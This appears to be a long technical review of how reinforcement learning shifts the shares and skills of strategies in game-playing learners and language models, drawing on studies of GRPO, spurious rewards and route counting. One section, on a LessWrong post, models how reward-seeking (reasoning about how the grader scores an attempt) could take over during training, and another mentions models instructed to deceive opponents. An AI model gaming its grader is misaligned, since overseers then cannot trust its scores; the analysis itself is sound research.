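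In Hawk-Dove, a hawk takes all the food from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks injure each other. A single policy-gradient learner in self-play ends up mixing the two actions at their equilibrium rates. In the population, the average is the same, but almost every learner specialises in one action, much as in Perepelitsa's model. Once the population average reaches equilibrium, both actions have the same expected payoff, so an individual gains nothing by moving towards the average. The learners specialise slowly, and Bouteiller and colleagues could not tell after 10,000 steps whether they would ever do so completely.

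In rock-paper-scissors, the extra factor of pᵢ in softmax policy gradient splits the agents into groups that each play mostly one action. Agents wander at first, but one that drifts close to a pure action has almost no gradient towards the other actions and becomes stuck. A few agents keep escaping to whichever action beats the largest group, so the majority action slowly rotates. NeuRD would remove the extra factor, so this diversity may come from the algorithm as much as from the game.

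The population average came close to a Nash equilibrium in every game, but Bouteiller and colleagues caution that this follows from random matching. If agents always played Hawk-Dove with the same partner, each pair would end up with one hawk and one dove, so half the population would be hawks whatever the equilibrium was.

*A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier simulation in which up to a million agents used deep reinforcement learning in a richer environment. The population changes resembled those predicted by the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to model predators and prey. This resemblance is weaker evidence than a fitted equation would be.

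### How people learn in repeated games

Erev and Roth (1998) tested reinforcement models on experiments in which people played a game for at least 100 rounds. Each game had only one equilibrium, which was in mixed strategies. Even a version with one adjustable parameter described people's choices better than the equilibrium did. Adding forgetting and experimentation improved its predictions.

The experimentation term passes a fraction ε of each reward to actions the player didn't choose. If the actions have a natural order, such as low, medium and high bids, the fraction goes to the neighbouring actions. For an action with two neighbours, and leaving out forgetting and the overall speed, the average change is:

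dxᵢ/dt = (1 − ε)xᵢfᵢ + (ε/2)(xᵢ₋₁fᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁fᵢ₊₁) − xᵢf̄

This is a replicator-mutator equation, with mutation only between similar actions. With ε = 0.2, an unused action gains share at a rate of 0.04, even if the player has never tried it, when a neighbouring action has a 40% share and a payoff of 1.

Rock-paper-scissors experiments test the predicted cycles more directly. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, groups of 12 people played 100 rounds with a tie worth 1 and a win worth 1.1, 2 or 4. The Nash equilibrium is an even mix in all three cases, but under the replicator equation, play spirals away from that mix only at 1.1. As predicted, lopsided distributions of choices occurred more often at 1.1 than at 2 or 4. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent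 cycles in groups of randomly matched players, which the equilibrium can't explain. They accounted for the cycles with a model of how individuals respond to the previous round, without adjusting any parameters. The cycles are evidence for frequency-dependent adjustment, but not for the replicator equation in particular, because many learning rules produce cycles in this game.

Other findings fit simple reinforcement less well. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* reviews evidence that people tend to repeat a winning move and switch after a losing one. When experimenters varied the size of the rewards, people's tendency to repeat wins changed but their tendency to switch after losses did not. If people simply added up payoffs, both should have changed. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022) found that people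 played nearly at random against computers they could not exploit. Against exploitable computers, they learned the winning pattern even when it required abandoning a move that had just won, so they were learning rules about the opponent as well as the value of each move.

### Language models in games

Some experiments with language models do not test the two-population equation, though they can look as if they do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program could read its opponent's code. After every ten-round match, the models saw the results and the other side's program, then wrote new programs. Some models had instructions to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive when it helped. The models instructed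 to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents.

The models adapt by reading about earlier matches, and training never changes their parameters. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner analyse how a population of these agents would evolve, they track the share of each type of agent, and the selection happens in the simulation. A replicator equation that takes its payoffs from fixed models can predict which type would spread if users copied the most successful one, but it can't test whether reinforcement learning changes how often a single model uses each strategy in the same way, because it assumes the equation.

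In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a language model for its payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it learned to defect. Its opponent was cooperative and didn't learn, so each action had a fixed payoff, as in the equation problem, even though the task is a game. Against an opponent that always cooperates, with the payoffs above, the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −2x(1 − x), and the learner's average payoff rises from 3 towards 5 as it defects more. If the opponent were learning too, both payoffs would fall towards 1. Testing the frequency-dependent equations would require training both models at once and recording how each one's share of cooperation changes with the other's.

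## How do the shares of reasoning strategies change in language models?

Researchers measure how training changes a language model's strategies by sampling answers before and after training, sorting them by method and comparing the counts. Cheng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, and a version they had trained with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. They used 240 questions and sampled 16 answers to each question from each model. The questions came from MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, two programming benchmarks (CodeContests and LiveCodeBench) and the science test GPQA-Diamond.

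### Counting routes

A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, labelled all 7,680 answers in two steps. It first read each answer separately, described the method used to reach the final conclusion and copied out the supporting passages. The method didn't have to be correct or complete, so a program with a bug could still reveal one, but a final answer alone couldn't. It then grouped the descriptions for each question into routes, without being told which model wrote each answer or whether the answer was correct. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, checked both steps, and labels that failed were corrected and checked again. Larger samples tend to contain more routes, so for each question the researchers compared equal numbers of answers with an identifiable route.

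The average number of distinct routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.38 to 0.78, which includes uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from labelling errors. The number fell on all six benchmarks, and most on the two programming benchmarks, even though the training problems were all mathematics. One LiveCodeBench problem is to find the smallest difference between two array elements at least x positions apart. Before training, eight of the 16 answers used binary search on a sorted list, six compared pairs with nested loops, and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 used binary search.

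A drop like this can happen without the model losing any useful alternatives. If a model starts with two correct methods and one that always fails, only the failing one disappears under the replicator equation, and the count falls from three to two. Cheng and colleagues counted routes whether or not they led to correct answers, so their averages combine the loss of bad methods with competition between good ones.

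Peng and colleagues found a similar narrowing in the choice of single tokens. During training, they tracked the probabilities of the model's first, second and lower-ranked candidates for the next token. Under GRPO, the gap between the top candidate and the rest widened. It widened faster when they trained only on correct answers, and more slowly but still steadily when they trained only on wrong ones. Token probabilities are easier to measure than strategies, but two different tokens can begin the same strategy.

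### Routes that appear only after training

Of the trained model's 3,840 answers, 487 (12.7%) followed a route that was missing from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. The untrained model may already have had those routes, because a sample of 16 answers can easily miss one. A route that the model uses in 4% of its answers has a 52% chance of being missed (0.96¹⁶ = 0.52), and a route that it uses in 17% has about a 5% chance.

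A second set of 16 answers from the untrained model would also contain some routes missing from the first set. The probability that the next answer uses an unseen route is roughly the number of routes seen exactly once divided by the number of answers. With 3.24 routes per question, at most about two can have appeared only once, so this probability could be anywhere from zero to about 14%. Cheng and colleagues don't report a baseline from resampling the untrained model, so it is unclear how much, if any, of the 12.7% comes from training.

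The individual cases are more convincing. On another LiveCodeBench question, binary search went from none of 16 answers to 11 of 16, so training almost certainly raised its share. Its share before training could still have been 5% or one in a million. A larger sample would narrow this range, since a route missing from 1,024 answers has a share below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Cheng and colleagues drew samples of that size for their coverage tests on five of the six benchmarks, but they labelled routes only in the smaller samples.

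### Code reasoning under different rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed one strategy through training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, often answers a question by writing a Python program and, because it can't run code, predicting the program's output. The researchers counted any answer containing the word "python" as code reasoning. Before training, 325 of the model's 500 answers to MATH-500 contained the word, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest.

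Code helped this model, so the gap did not arise only because the model used code on easier problems. When the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by more than 20 points.

They then trained the model with GRPO under five different rewards. The table gives the results on MATH-500 after 150 steps.

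| Reward given for | Answers with code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 65% | 49.4% |
| Correct answers | 47% | 78.2% |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 72% | 76.4% |
| Any answer in the required format | 93% | 71.4% |
| Selected wrong answers | 86% | 73.6% |
| Nothing (random, half of all answers) | 82% | 65.0% |

Under the correct reward, the share of code reasoning rose sharply and then fell below its starting value. This reversal can't happen on a single problem under the replicator, softmax policy gradient or GRPO equations if there are two strategies with fixed accuracy, because the better one gains throughout. Shao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the model's growing accuracy in natural language, which would change the payoffs. An average over 500 problems could also rise and then fall if code gained quickly on some problems and lost slowly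 on others, and the published averages don't rule this out.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used code in 92% of its answers, although it was less accurate with code (39.9%) than without it (61.5%). Training with correct rewards reduced its use of code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found the same for this model on logic puzzles, while format and random rewards had no significant effect. In these experiments, correct rewards eventually led both models to use more natural language, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B first used more code.

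### Why random rewards had any effect

If rewards are assigned at random, every strategy receives the same average reward, so the equations predict no systematic change in shares. Yet training with random rewards eventually raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's code share to 95.6%. After 300 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points under correct rewards.

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace this to clipping. GRPO clips penalties as well as rewards, so it also stops pushing a token down once its probability has fallen by more than a set fraction since sampling. Suppose the limit is 20% in both directions and the rewards are random. A token that moves past either limit gets pushed back, because only penalties still act on it above the upper limit and only rewards below the lower one. A token with a probability of 85% can't rise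 by 20%, because that would take it past 100%, so only the lower limit affects it and the net push is upward. Common continuations therefore gain at the expense of rare ones, even though the reward carries no information.

The researchers tested this by removing clipping in three ways. Without it, random rewards did not reproduce the rise in code use and accuracy over 650 steps, and runs with different random seeds improved or got worse by chance. This is fairly good evidence that clipping matters in their setup, but others dispute how much it explains.

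*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable graders, describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, accuracy improved steadily only with correct rewards. The other explanation is that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that strong models from several families can gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training questions were uncontaminated and that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's probabilities are. The question is still open, according to the review, because the studies used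 different prompts, clipping settings and models.

Memorised test problems could explain why accuracy rose under random rewards, but they don't obviously explain why the model wrote more code. The accuracy gain is also less impressive than it looks. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least improve accuracy more than a few worked examples in the prompt would. In Shao and colleagues' results, the fixed opening about Python gave 64.4% accuracy without training, nearly the same as 150 steps of training with random rewards.

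### One format displaces the others

The developers of Qwen haven't published its training data, so outsiders can only guess where its habits come from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known data. They mixed general mathematical text with up to three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain programs in two recognisably different formats, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models further on the GSM8K school-level mathematics problems, using proximal policy optimization, and could see which format each answer followed.

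In a model with 150 million parameters trained on all three sets, TinyGSM's format almost completely replaced the other two within the first pass through the problems. Accuracy rose most during the same period. GRPO produced the same concentration, though less stably.

The most common format at the start of reinforcement learning did not always remain the most common. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM format, and ended up using TinyGSM's, as the replicator equation predicts. But when the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original data, the model ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its accuracy fell, even though the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate.

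No choice of exponent in the equations readily accounts for the second result. Under softmax policy gradient, a more common but less accurate format can gain share only by displacing even less accurate answers, and here the two formats made up about 90% of answers from the start. The mismatch was even clearer in a larger model, with a billion parameters, where natural language became the most common format despite having the lowest starting share of the three and being less accurate than the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at answering correctly in natural language, which would mean that skill changed during training.

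The KL penalty worked as its formula suggests. With a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the model kept producing some natural-language answers alongside those in TinyGSM's format. Single-attempt accuracy ended up about the same under both penalties, but coverage at 64 attempts held steady under the stronger one and declined towards the end of training under the weaker one.

### Verification and backtracking

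A model can also change how it carries out a method. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning behaviours: checking intermediate results (verification), abandoning an approach that fails (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target (backward chaining). Their task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

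Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose as it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama did little of either throughout.

To test whether the starting behaviours caused the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that contained them. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong final answers helped just as much, as long as they showed the behaviours, but fine-tuning on filler text of the same length left accuracy at 30–35%. These results fit the rule that reinforcement learning can't amplify behaviours that are absent, or nearly absent, from the model's samples.

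One answer can contain several of these behaviours, so their frequencies, unlike shares, don't have to add up to one. They still seem to compete. When the examples contained all four, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. When the examples paired backtracking with only one of the latter two, that behaviour remained in use. What happened to a behaviour therefore depended on which others were in the examples. The replicator equation has this property too, but the experiment didn't measure payoffs, so it can't test the equation.

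The measured frequencies also depend on how the model words its reasoning. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A classifier that looks for explicit checks may record this as less verification, even though the model still rejects wrong combinations.

### Why coverage can rise or fall

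Shifts in strategy shares can move Pass@1 and Pass@1024 in opposite directions, because the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts depends mostly on those the model rarely solves. Cheng and colleagues measured both metrics for their Qwen model and for Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model they trained on the same mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
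|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Qwen, CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

BoxNet is a set of planning puzzles about moving coloured boxes to their targets. After training, Qwen and Gemma each solved more of these puzzles at least once, but average accuracy rose for Qwen and fell for Gemma. Gemma gave 2,819 fewer correct answers on the 16 puzzles it could solve both before and after training, and 1,011 correct answers on 14 puzzles it had never solved before training.

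Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage must change under two conditions, assuming an answer is correct exactly when its strategy is valid for the problem. Let α be a fraction of the problems in a benchmark and N the number of attempts, with N greater than ln(4/α).

- *Strategy loss* lowers coverage. If training removes every valid strategy on at least a fraction α of the problems, and the untrained model's success probability was above ln(4/α)/N on all but a fraction α/4 of them, then Pass@N falls by more than α/2.
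- *Rare-strategy amplification* raises coverage. If the untrained model's success probability was at most 1/(4N) on at least a fraction α of the problems, and the trained model's is above ln(4/α)/N on all but a fraction α/4, then Pass@N rises by more than α/4.

With N = 1,024 and α = 10%, the two thresholds are 0.36% and 0.024%. A problem with a success probability of 0.36% has about a 2.5% chance of going unsolved in 1,024 attempts, while one at 0.024% has at least a 75% chance. Moving a tenth of the problems across this narrow range changes coverage by several points but hardly affects Pass@1. Neither condition requires a new strategy, because changes in the shares of existing ones can produce both the losses and the gains.

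The theorem's conditions are strict, and they are sufficient but not necessary. For amplification, nearly all problems must end up above the upper threshold, which implies a final coverage of at least 56% for any α. Qwen reached only 51% on BoxNet, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the benchmark that best illustrates it. The mechanism could still operate on some of the puzzles. On one of them, Gemma's correct answers rose from 0 to 749 out of 1,024, so its success probability rose from below about 0.3% to 73%.

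The AIME results are much weaker evidence. Each competition has only 30 questions, and the drop on AIME 2024 comes from two questions, one of which the untrained model had answered correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two questions, with correct answers increasing from zero to 24 on one and from zero to one on the other. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce about one correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Most of these changes could easily be luck, and Cheng and colleagues' significance test gives p = 0.5 for each year.

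CodeContests provides a clearer case of loss. Training a second Qwen model on mathematics and programming together raised Pass@1 from 19.7% to 31.6% but lowered coverage from 238 of 377 problems to 228. The model lost 22 problems and gained 12, a difference that could be due to chance. But the untrained model had solved one of the lost problems in 375 of 1,024 attempts. That problem asks for the sum of all pairwise differences among up to 100,000 numbers, and at least one of the correct programs sorted the numbers first, which makes the calculation fast. After training, every program ran out of time. The fall from 37% to zero is far too large to be sampling error and is consistent with the loss of an efficient method.

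### Does training add new abilities?

These results are relevant to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that trained models did better than their untrained versions when given few attempts, but solved fewer problems when given many. Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training broadened the range of problems models could solve.

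Both findings can be true, on different benchmarks. If a model already solves nearly every problem given enough attempts before reinforcement learning, as Qwen does on MATH-500, training can add little coverage and may lose some rare successes. Training can add more if the model's initial coverage is low, as on BoxNet. Cheng and colleagues observe this pattern in their results and say it broadly agrees with earlier work.

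The length of training could also matter. Under the GRPO equation, a strategy that starts with a share of 0.1% takes about 12 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. A short run might therefore amplify the common strategies and leave the rare ones nearly unchanged, while a longer run might amplify some of the rare ones too. This would help explain Liu and colleagues' result without assuming that training created new strategies. However, long training can also suppress a rare strategy completely before it spreads, so the equations don't imply that longer training always broadens coverage.

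Pass@N can't settle the dispute because it counts solved problems, not the methods used to solve them. A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change how trained and untrained models compare.

### Predicting later scores from early training

If changing strategy shares drive improvement, the early part of a training run might predict the rest. Cheng and colleagues tested two formulas, in which C is the computation spent so far and R₀ is the score before training:

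- *log-sigmoid*: R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)
- *log-linear*: R(C) = R₀ + B_lin ln(C/C_ref)

The log-sigmoid curve levels off at a ceiling A. C_mid is the computation at which the score is halfway to A, and the exponent B controls how steeply the curve rises. Under the log-linear formula, each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, without limit. The researchers fitted both curves to scores from the first 200 training steps. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation, and compared the new scores with the predictions.

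Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps well and were often almost indistinguishable. Their predictions diverged afterwards, and neither was consistently more accurate. The log-linear formula was more accurate for the model trained only on mathematics. The scores of the model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, so the log-linear formula increasingly overestimated them, and the log-sigmoid formula was more accurate on MATH-500, AIME, the planning test ACPBench and the average score. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. The average over five benchmarks was also easier to predict than individual scores.

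The fitted ceilings are particularly unreliable. For the mixed model on LiveCodeBench, the same scores give a ceiling of 48.5% when computation is measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it is measured in training steps. For the mathematics-only model on the same benchmark, the fitted ceiling is 100%, the maximum allowed value, and the halfway point is far beyond the end of training. A developer couldn't use these figures to estimate how much further a model might improve.

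Cheng and colleagues derive both formulas from the growth of valid strategies under softmax policy gradient, but the derivation covers a single training problem and assumes that skill has stopped changing. It also guarantees a close fit only over a limited range of strategy shares, and almost any smooth curve fits well over a short enough range. Under the replicator equation, the odds of using a valid strategy grow exponentially with time, whereas under the log-sigmoid formula, progress towards the ceiling grows as a power of computation. A long training run on a single problem could distinguish the two, but benchmark scores average over many problems of different difficulty, so a good fit to them is weak evidence about which equation governs the shares.

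## What if the model also gets better at each strategy?

A model that often solves equations by algebra may also make fewer algebra mistakes as training goes on. Its average reward then rises both because it chooses better strategies more often and because it carries out each one better. Most of the equations so far describe only how often the model chooses each strategy and take its skill at each one as given.

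### Splitting a gain in reward

If strategy i has share pᵢ and skill sᵢ, the average reward is R = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ. With primes for the values after training, the change is:

R′ − R = Σᵢ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) sᵢ + Σᵢ pᵢ′ (sᵢ′ − sᵢ)

The first sum is the gain from the change in shares, with skills held at their old values, and the second is the gain from the change in skills, with shares held at their new values. Biologists use the same decomposition, called the Price equation, to separate selection among types from change within them.

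| Strategy | Share before | Success before | Share after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 70% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 30% | 35% |

Average success in this example rises from 32% to 42%. With the new shares and the old skills, it would be 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 30% = 37%, so five points come from the change in shares and the other five from the improvement in skill.

The split is the same in either order only because both skills rose by the same amount. Suppose A had improved to 60% and B had stayed at 30%, with the same change in shares. Success would rise by 19 points, to 51%. Counting the change in shares first attributes 5 points to shares and 14 to skill, while counting the change in skill first attributes 15 to shares and 4 to skill. The 10-point difference comes from the model both using A more and getting better at it, so it can't be assigned to either cause alone.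 Measuring at many checkpoints and adding up the small steps mostly removes the ambiguity, because the product of two small changes is negligible. Even then, the split doesn't show causation, since A's share may have grown because the model got better at it.

The split between shares and skill also depends on how the answers are labeled. In the problem x² − y² = 45, average success rises by 70 points under the replicator equation. If full search and short search have separate labels, the whole gain comes from shares. If both are labeled "search", 41 points come from shares and 29 from skill. Giving every distinct text its own label would make skill constant, since the grader always gives the same text the same score, while giving all texts one label would attribute the whole gain to skill. So a claim that training "mostly selects" or "mostly improves" is meaningful only relative to a particular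 set of labels.

### When shares and skills change together

*Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026 on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out a small model of a learner whose shares and skills change at the same time. Its example of a rare strategy is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how the grader will score an attempt and acting on that. The other strategy is everything else the model does to solve the task. With p for the share of the rare strategy, s₁ for its skill and s₀ for the skill of the common one, the expected reward on a single task is:

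R = p s₁ + (1 − p) s₀

The post compares the dynamics to the replicator equation, with the addition that each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses its strategy and levels off at the same maximum. The following equations are a reconstruction from that verbal description:

dp/dt = α p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)

ds₁/dt = β₁ p s₁(1 − s₁)

ds₀/dt = β₀ (1 − p) s₀(1 − s₀)

The constants α, β₁ and β₀ are *learnabilities*, which set how fast the share and the two skills respond to training. A rare strategy gets little practice because of the factor p in the second equation, while the common strategy gets nearly all the practice.

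A rare strategy can prevail because it starts with a large enough *skill gap*, s₁ − s₀. Its share grows as long as the gap is positive, but the common strategy is improving in the meantime and may close the gap first. If the rare strategy's own skill stays fixed, which is roughly right while the model hardly uses it, the race has an exact solution. Starting from share p₀, the rare strategy's share when the gap closes is:

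p₀ exp[(α/β₀) D], with D = s₁ ln(s₁/s₀) + (1 − s₁) ln[(1 − s₁)/(1 − s₀)]

Here s₀ is the common strategy's starting skill. If the formula gives a number above 1, the gap never closes and the rare strategy takes over.

Suppose the rare strategy starts with a share of 1% and succeeds 90% of the time, while the common one succeeds 30% of the time, so D is 0.79. If β₀ is 0.1α, the rare strategy takes over, and the common one stops improving at a success rate of about 52% because the model no longer uses it. If β₀ is 0.3α, the rare strategy's share peaks at 14%. By then the common strategy also succeeds 90% of the time, and as it improves further, the rare strategy dies out. The rare strategy takes over only if β₀ is below 0.17α, or below 0.11α if its starting share is 0.1%.

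Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits of p, s₁ and s₀ would also fit the post's description, but it makes it much harder for rare strategies to grow. For the rare strategy to reach a share of one half, β₀ would have to be below about 0.035α if the strategy starts at 1%, and below 0.0036α if it starts at 0.1%. Reducing the starting share tenfold therefore makes the requirement about ten times as strict, instead of a third stricter.

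The other route in *Physics of RL* is a *learnability gap*, in which the two strategies start out equally good but the rare one improves fast enough to overtake the common one. In the equations above, this requires β₁p to exceed β₀(1 − p), so a strategy with a 1% share must learn more than 99 times as fast per use as its rival. At a 35% share, twice as fast is enough. Natural language may have overtaken code this way in Shao and colleagues' experiment, where it began at 35% of answers and was less accurate at first.

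As the model's success rate with both strategies approaches 100%, they earn nearly the same reward, and their shares stop changing, whatever values they have reached. The final mixture can therefore reflect which strategy improved first.

The model assumes that practice at one strategy doesn't help the other, which the post itself calls probably unrealistic. Better arithmetic would help both algebra and search. A footnote proposes a variant in which the rare strategy benefits from the common one's progress but not the other way round, and this would make it easier for the rare strategy to win. The post has no experiments. It suggests fine-tuning a language model so that one way of reasoning has a known skill advantage, training it on one task at a time and checking whether larger gaps lead to faster takeovers. (It also extends the model to many tasks at once, where transfer changes the race.)

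### Do success rates within a strategy stay the same?

If skill hardly changed during training, the share equations would be enough. Chen, Li and Zou (2026) argue in *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* that this is often nearly true. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that success rates within a reasoning pattern, their term for a strategy, stayed relatively stable, while the more successful patterns became more common.

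For the mathematics tasks, the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, summarise the patterns in a sample of answers from the model without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 then sorted all the answers from both models into those patterns. For long sums, the researchers grouped answers by the number of lines of working, with one or two lines as the first pattern, three or four as the next, and so on.

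Each of the main mathematics tasks consisted of 32 variants of one problem, and each model answered every variant 64 times. In one task, the model had to find the smallest number of coins per bag that satisfies a set of conditions, and it could use modular arithmetic or search through an inequality. To measure how often a model succeeded with a given pattern, the researchers gave it the opening of an answer that followed the pattern and let it finish. The openings came from the model without reinforcement learning, so both models continued from the same partial reasoning.

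This design is good at isolating the effect of which pattern the model chooses, but it can miss improvements in skill. If training makes a model better at setting up the modular equation, the measurement won't register the improvement when the borrowed opening already contains the equation. The categories can also miss new methods, because they come only from answers produced without reinforcement learning. A new method in the trained model either gets an old label or fits none.

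The choice of models is a further weakness. The mathematics tests compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a model from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, so the two models probably share a base model, rather than one being trained from the other. A comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models covered only one question from each of four sources. The trained model, QwQ-32B, favoured the patterns that had given Qwen2.5-32B its highest accuracy. The researchers could not measure QwQ's own success rates within patterns because they could access it only through an online interface.

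Even with these tests, the evidence supports only a tendency toward stable success rates. The paper reports consistent rates on an algebra task and a competition problem, but elsewhere says only that they sometimes remain stable. Its explanation for the stability is that learning which pattern suits a question is easier for a model than learning to carry out the pattern without mistakes.

### Fast and slow selection

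Chen and colleagues build their theory on a softmax over patterns with constant success rates. They prove that training can proceed in two ways:

- If the model's overall accuracy at the start is higher than the success rate of every pattern except the best one, the best pattern's share rises steadily. The time needed to bring the share of all other patterns below ε is at most proportional to 1/ε.
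- If the second-best pattern's success rate is above the overall accuracy, that pattern also gains from training and can hold back the best one. The researchers call this an *entanglement stage*. Their limit on its length depends on γ, the combined share of all patterns except the second-best, divided by the share of the best. The limit grows faster than exponentially in γ.

In the earlier example with shares of 5%, 70% and 25% for the best, second-best and failing strategies, γ is (0.05 + 0.25)/0.05 = 6. In a numerical solution of the softmax policy-gradient equation, the best strategy's share falls to a little over 1% and starts to recover only after about 240 units of time. It overtakes the second-best strategy after roughly 900 units, compared with 26 under the replicator equation. The theorem gives a time by which the stage must end, so the actual delay can be much shorter.

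Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples that use the best pattern can avoid the delay by raising that pattern's share, so that reinforcement learning starts from the fast case. In the long-sums task, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on different mixtures of patterns before reinforcement learning. As the theory predicts, some of the resulting models converged quickly on the best pattern, while others did so only after a slow start.

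An experiment on individual tokens fits the idea that training mainly changes a few decisions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team, reports that trained and untrained models make nearly the same next-token predictions at most positions. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the untrained model's answers recovered the gain from training, and the reverse substitution removed it. But a decisive token could be the first word of a better method or the correct digit in a sum, so this result doesn't show whether training changed which strategy the model chooses or how well it carries out each one.

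### Holding the strategy fixed

A more direct way to measure skill is to give a model only one strategy. *Select and Improve* does this with arithmetic modulo 11, in which arbitrary symbols replace the numbers so that the model can't rely on familiar sums. *Evaluation* problems give a starting value and a list of operations to apply, and *inversion* problems give the result and ask for the starting value. The two strategies are reasoning forwards, by applying the operations in order, and reasoning backwards, by starting from the result and undoing them. Forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion, but either strategy can in principle solve both kinds of problem.

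The researchers fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five steps. One was trained only on forward reasoning, one only on backward reasoning, and one on a random mix of both. They then trained each version with GRPO, either on more problems with two to five steps or on problems with six to nine. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine steps.

| Version and problem type | Before GRPO | After GRPO, 2–5 steps | After GRPO, 6–9 steps |
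|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only, inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Backward only, evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Forward only, inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Forward only, evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Both, inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |
| Both, evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |

The backward-only version had no other strategy to switch to, so its rise from 39% to 96% on inversion is a gain in skill. The gain appeared only when the training problems were harder than the fine-tuning examples. The version with both strategies learned to match the strategy to the problem within about 40 training steps, and its accuracy kept rising long afterwards.

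*Select and Improve* identifies selection as the larger source of improvement. This is clearly right for evaluation problems, because forward reasoning was already nearly perfect. For inversion problems, the answer depends on which change is counted first, even though the training run is the same. If we estimate the skills from the single-strategy versions, an even mixture of the two strategies would start at about 25%. Switching entirely to backward reasoning at its old skill adds 14 points, and then improving that skill adds 57. If the improvement is counted first, it adds 29 points and selection adds 43.

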